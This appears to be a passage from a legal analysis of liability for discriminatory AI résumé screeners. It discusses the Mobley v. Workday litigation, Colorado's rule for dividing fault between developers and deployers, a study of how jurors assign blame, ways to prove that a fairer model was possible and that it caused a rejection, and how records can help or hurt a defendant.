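A warning is a poor substitute for a correction that only the developer can make. If the developer tells employers that its screener underrates women, they still can't retrain the model without proxies (Precaution A). But the warning helps show that an employer who kept using the screener knew about the risk.

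### Mobley v. Workday

In February 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in what is now the leading American case on a vendor's responsibility. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's AI hiring tools and got none of them, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Some rejections allegedly came within hours. His résumé listed Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which could have signaled his race.

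Federal discrimination statutes cover employers, employment agencies and employers' agents, so Mobley had to argue that Workday, a software company, was one of these. In January 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint, which called Workday an employment agency. Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024) explains that he had not alleged whether the software applied the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or both.

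Mobley amended the complaint, and the EEOC filed a brief supporting him. According to the law firm Seyfarth, Lin again rejected the employment agency theory in July 2024 because the complaint did not show that Workday recruited candidates, but she let Mobley argue that Workday was the employers' agent. Under this theory, employers had delegated to the software the traditional hiring task of rejecting some applicants and recommending others. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination.

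An agent can be liable for disparate impact without being careless, so the ruling did not set a standard of care. It still matters for negligence, because a court deciding whether a developer owed applicants a duty of care would look at similar facts, such as how much of the decision the software makes and who configures it.

In May 2025 Lin let applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim as a group. Mobley had to clear only a "low bar" at that stage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

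On June 22, 2026, Lin refused to dismiss most of the later additions to the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She held that California's discrimination law can protect applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly took part in the unlawful conduct from its California headquarters. She also let stand a claim that the software screens people out through proxies for disability, such as gaps in their employment history. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not added it through the proper procedure.

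Workday replied that the claims are false, that its technology looks only at job qualifications, and that it rigorously tests its products to confirm they don't harm protected groups. Looking only at qualifications is a weak answer to a claim about proxies, because a work history can reveal an illness as well as experience. Testing is a better answer if the results show no harm to those groups.

In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately against her ruling that applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age discrimination law. The plaintiffs asked her in September to certify classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed that request on November 10 and asked her to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes its arguments:

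- Recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court could judge only job by job whether Workday acted as an agent.
- Two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and each customer switches them on and configures them.
- For most people in the age group, there is no evidence that the AI features ever scored them.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the available data don't include it, and gave no opinion on causation.

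Workday also says that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This comparison proves little because most applicants would face rejection or silence with or without AI. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers made more than 27 million offers through Workday's recruiting system in 2024 and received more than 356 million applications, about 13 for each offer. A more useful comparison would measure whether the gaps between groups were larger at the 112 employers than at the others.

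Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software disadvantaged any group, whether it caused anyone's rejection, or whether Workday was in fact the employers' agent.

### Colorado's rule on shared fault

In a new law, SB 26-189, the Colorado General Assembly confirmed that both developers and deployers can be liable under the state's discrimination laws for decisions that an automated system materially influenced. Courts must divide responsibility between them according to their relative fault. This rule does not extend to ordinary negligence claims.

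Suppose an applicant wins $100,000, and the jury assigns 70% of the fault to the developer and 30% to the employer. The developer would owe $70,000 and the employer $30,000. Under joint and several liability, the applicant could collect the full $100,000 from either firm. The act doesn't create joint and several liability, but it preserves any that existing law allows. Without it, if the developer had gone bankrupt, the applicant might collect only the employer's $30,000.

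Under this rule, a court will have to compare the two firms' fault even in a disparate-impact case, and the act contains no method for doing so. The natural approach is to consider which precautions each firm could have taken, so Colorado judges may start to define reasonable care for AI bias in cases that aren't about negligence.

A developer is liable under the rule only for uses that it intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. If a landlord adapts the résumé screener to choose tenants, the developer is not liable under this rule, even if it could have foreseen the use, but it could be liable if its sales staff configured the screener for the landlord. The act also excludes general-purpose chatbots that nobody markets or configures for such decisions, provided that an acceptable use policy forbids using them that way. Contract terms and marketing therefore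 matter more here than in negligence, where a developer may have to guard against foreseeable misuse.

The act also voids contract terms that make one firm pay for the other's discrimination. Otherwise, a powerful vendor might require every customer to cover its legal costs and damages, and would have little reason to pay for Precaution A. Colorado already voids similar terms in construction contracts. *C.R.S. Section 13-21-111.5*, reproduced by Public.Law, records the legislature's reasoning that making companies responsible for their own actions would improve workplace safety. The AI law has an exception for uses the developer did not intend, as long as the developer supplied the required documentation. Firms can still buy insurance, which weakens the incentive to take precautions unless insurers charge more to firms that don't test.

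### How jurors might divide the fault

Jurors may want to blame the AI system itself, which can't pay damages. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people reassign that blame in a November 2026 experiment with 199 American adults recruited online. Each participant read two of four stories, which were about a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. Participants divided fault among the victim, the company offering the AI system, the person using it and the system itself, then divided it again after being told that an AI system can't be legally at fault.

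Of the 190 participants whose answers passed the relevant checks, 69 (36%) had blamed the AI system in at least one story. One gave 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the company's AI system. After learning the rule, this participant gave the AI none of the fault, yet the company's share fell to 30%, while the victim's rose to 25% and the user's to 45%.

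How often this pattern occurs depends on how one thinks the AI's share of the blame should be redistributed. If the company should absorb all of it, 71 of 97 answers (73%) shifted blame to the victim or the user. If everyone's share should grow in proportion, 26 of 95 answers (27%) did.

In a final round, some participants learned about legal rules that set a fault threshold, under which a small change in fault can greatly change what the victim receives. They rarely changed their answers enough to move a party across the threshold.

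The study didn't separate the developer of a model from the company offering it to users, and its participants decided alone, without hearing from lawyers or other jurors. None of the stories involved bias. A rejected applicant has usually done nothing careless, so jurors would have less reason to shift blame to the victim. They might shift it to the employer, which is the user when it asks a chatbot to assess résumés. The study still gives claimants' lawyers a reason to describe who chose the training data, skipped the test or raised the cut-off, rather than say that "the algorithm" discriminated.

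Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for firms that deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. That would help an applicant if jurors put too much blame on a firm that couldn't pay, but not if they put too much on the applicant.

### Getting the evidence

Applicants often don't know that an AI system assessed them, or who made it. Colorado's law should help, because rejected applicants will be able to ask for the system's name, version and developer, to the extent that the employer has this information. The records that employers and developers must keep may also include version numbers and logs of changes. An expert would need those details to test the version that made the decision, since the current one may behave differently.

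The next obstacle is access to the model and data. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) examined 15 American enforcement actions and lawsuits and identified barriers to information and missing data on protected groups as two of the main practical problems. Missing data is a problem in the age claim against Workday. An expert can sometimes estimate age from graduation dates, but the defense could attack the errors in those estimates.

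Even when a company has tested for bias, plaintiffs may be unable to get the results. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a list of developments in the case, reports a June 2026 ruling that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data. Privilege generally covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice but not the underlying facts, so plaintiffs' experts can still run their own tests on any data and software they obtain.

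Privilege can hurt the defendant too. Courts usually don't let a party rely on privileged evidence while hiding it from the other side. Workday can tell reporters that it tests rigorously, but to prove this to a jury with privileged test results, it would probably have to disclose them. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider privileged processes for evaluating bias. A company that follows this advice for every test may have little evidence it can use to prove that it took care. It is better to treat routine tests before each release as ordinary business records, and to use privileged analysis for advice about a particular legal risk.

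### Proving that a fairer model was possible

A claimant who has to show that the developer could have built a fairer model may not need to build one, because Cen and colleagues propose a way to estimate whether such a model exists.

They use a curve, the Pareto frontier, that shows the best performance a model could achieve at each selection-rate gap. If the disputed screener lies on the curve, narrowing its gap would make it perform worse. If it lies well away from the curve, a fairer model with equal performance should exist. Drawing the curve for a large model would normally require training many large models. The researchers instead derived a formula for estimating it from small ones:

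1. The claimant obtains test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the disputed model's size and the amount of data used to train it.
2. An expert trains as few as seven small models that strike different balances between performance and fairness.
3. The expert uses their results to fill in the unknown values in the formula.
4. The formula then predicts the curve for a model as large as the disputed one.

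For example, suppose the disputed screener has a nine-point gap and an error score of 0.50. If the formula predicts that a model of the same size could achieve the same error score with a six-point gap, the claimant has evidence that the developer could have narrowed the gap by three points without losing performance. The method can also estimate the resources needed to reach a given result, which would help a court estimate the burden in the Hand formula.

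The formula sets an upper limit on the error of the best possible models. A screener whose error exceeds the limit for its own gap should therefore have a better alternative, but a screener below the limit might have one too. This makes it easier for a claimant to use the method to show that a fairer model exists than for a developer to show that none does.

The mathematical result depends on assumptions about how the data arise and on a symmetry condition that the best models must satisfy. It measures fairness only by selection rates and performance only by binary cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. In small experiments on synthetic data, the formula still worked when some of the theoretical conditions did not hold. Real résumés and managers' ratings are messier, so a judge deciding whether to admit the method should look for evidence that it predicts the results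 of large models trained on real hiring data.

The defendant would also have to hand over the training sample and the two estimates. This is less than handing over the whole model, but a developer may still claim that the information is a trade secret. A court can limit who sees it with a protective order.

### Would a fairer model have chosen this applicant?

The existence of a fairer model doesn't prove that it would have advanced the person suing. Páez's proposal to reverse the burden of proof on breach would not solve this problem.

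In the running example, the screener rejects 15,800 protected-group applicants a year, and Precaution A would have given the group 600 more interviews. If nothing else distinguishes the rejected applicants, each had about a 3.8% chance of being given one of those interviews. Civil claimants normally have to prove causation on the balance of probabilities, which means a chance above 50%. Closing the whole gap would have raised each applicant's chance to only 11.4%. Even if the screener had rejected everyone in the protected group, an unbiased screener that advanced 30% would have given each person only a 30% chance. With a screener this selective, group statistics alone can't prove that a particular applicant lost an interview.

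An expert can learn more by rerunning the applicant's own résumé. If the applicant says the screener marked the résumé down for the word "women's", the expert can remove the word and see whether the score crosses the cut-off. Because a language model may give different answers to the same request, the expert should repeat the test many times and compare how often each version succeeds. If the employer advanced only the highest-ranked applicants, the expert would also need to rescore the other applicants.

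Equally accurate and equally fair models can select different people, so a claimant could keep training corrected models until one selected the claimant's résumé. A fairer test would apply the correction the developer allegedly should have made and repeat the training, perhaps 100 times. If 70 of the resulting models advanced the applicant, the omission probably kept that person from getting an interview. If only 20 did, the claim would fail under the ordinary rule.

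Even the applicant with 70 favorable results has not proved that they would have gotten the job. If an interview has a 10% chance of leading to an offer, their chance of getting the job would have been only 7%.

### Can an applicant recover for a lost chance?

Some courts treat the lost chance as the injury and award a share of the full loss. In 1983 the Washington Supreme Court let a family sue over a late cancer diagnosis that had reduced a patient's chance of survival from 39% to 25%. American courts that accept the doctrine have mostly confined it to medical malpractice. But the Seventh Circuit suggested in *Doll v. Brown* (1996), an employment discrimination case, that the doctrine suited disputes over competitive promotions.

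English law has a precedent resembling a lost job interview. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), one of 50 finalists for 12 acting engagements missed the interview because the organizer had not given her a reasonable opportunity to attend. The court upheld an award of £100 for the lost chance. But she had a contract with the organizer, and a rejected job applicant has none with the AI developer. In 2005 the House of Lords refused to compensate a patient for a reduced chance of recovery caused by medical negligence.

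Under a lost-chance rule, an applicant in the running example who had certainly lost an interview could claim $1,000, or 10% of the job's $10,000 value. If the evidence showed only a 3.8% chance of losing the interview, the claim would be worth about $38. Paying that to all 15,800 rejected applicants would total about $600,000, the same as the harm Precaution A would have prevented. Under the ordinary rule, the developer might pay nothing, even though it omitted a precaution worth three times its cost.

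The economic case for recovery is therefore strong, but the first applicant to sue would have to persuade a court to extend the doctrine beyond medicine and to allow a negligence claim for pure economic loss. Few people would sue for $38, so the claim would also have to be brought as a class action. Discrimination law offers some precedent. When courts could not tell whom an employer would have hired, they have sometimes calculated the group's total lost pay and divided it among the members.

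### Records that help or hurt a defendant

The same document can support either side, depending on what the firm did next.

| Record | How it can help | How it can hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Group comparison with the date, version, prompts and cut-off | Proves what the firm checked and knew | Reveals a gap that the firm ignored |
| Models the developer rejected | Documents a search and the reasons for its choice | Identifies a fairer model it could have used |
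| Settings and change logs | Trace a gap to the other firm's decision | Trace it to the defendant's own |
| Scores for individual applicants | May prove that the tool never assessed the claimant | Let an expert reconstruct the decision |
| Recruiters' reviews | Show that people sometimes overruled the tool | Show that they approved nearly every score within seconds |
| Warnings to customers | Show that the employer knew about a limitation | Prove that the developer knew about it too |

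A careful firm is often at greater risk from missing records than from its own conduct. A developer with no settings log can't show that an employer raised the cut-off, and an employer without applicant scores may be unable to show that the tool played no part in a rejection.

Deleting records after a dispute begins is worse, because American courts can penalize a firm that fails to preserve electronic evidence it should have kept for a lawsuit. In federal court, if the firm destroyed the evidence to keep it from the other side, the judge may tell jurors to presume that it was unfavorable to the firm. Firms therefore need a way to pause routine deletion when an applicant complains, and the contract between the developer and the employer should specify which of them keeps the old model, the prompts and the scores.
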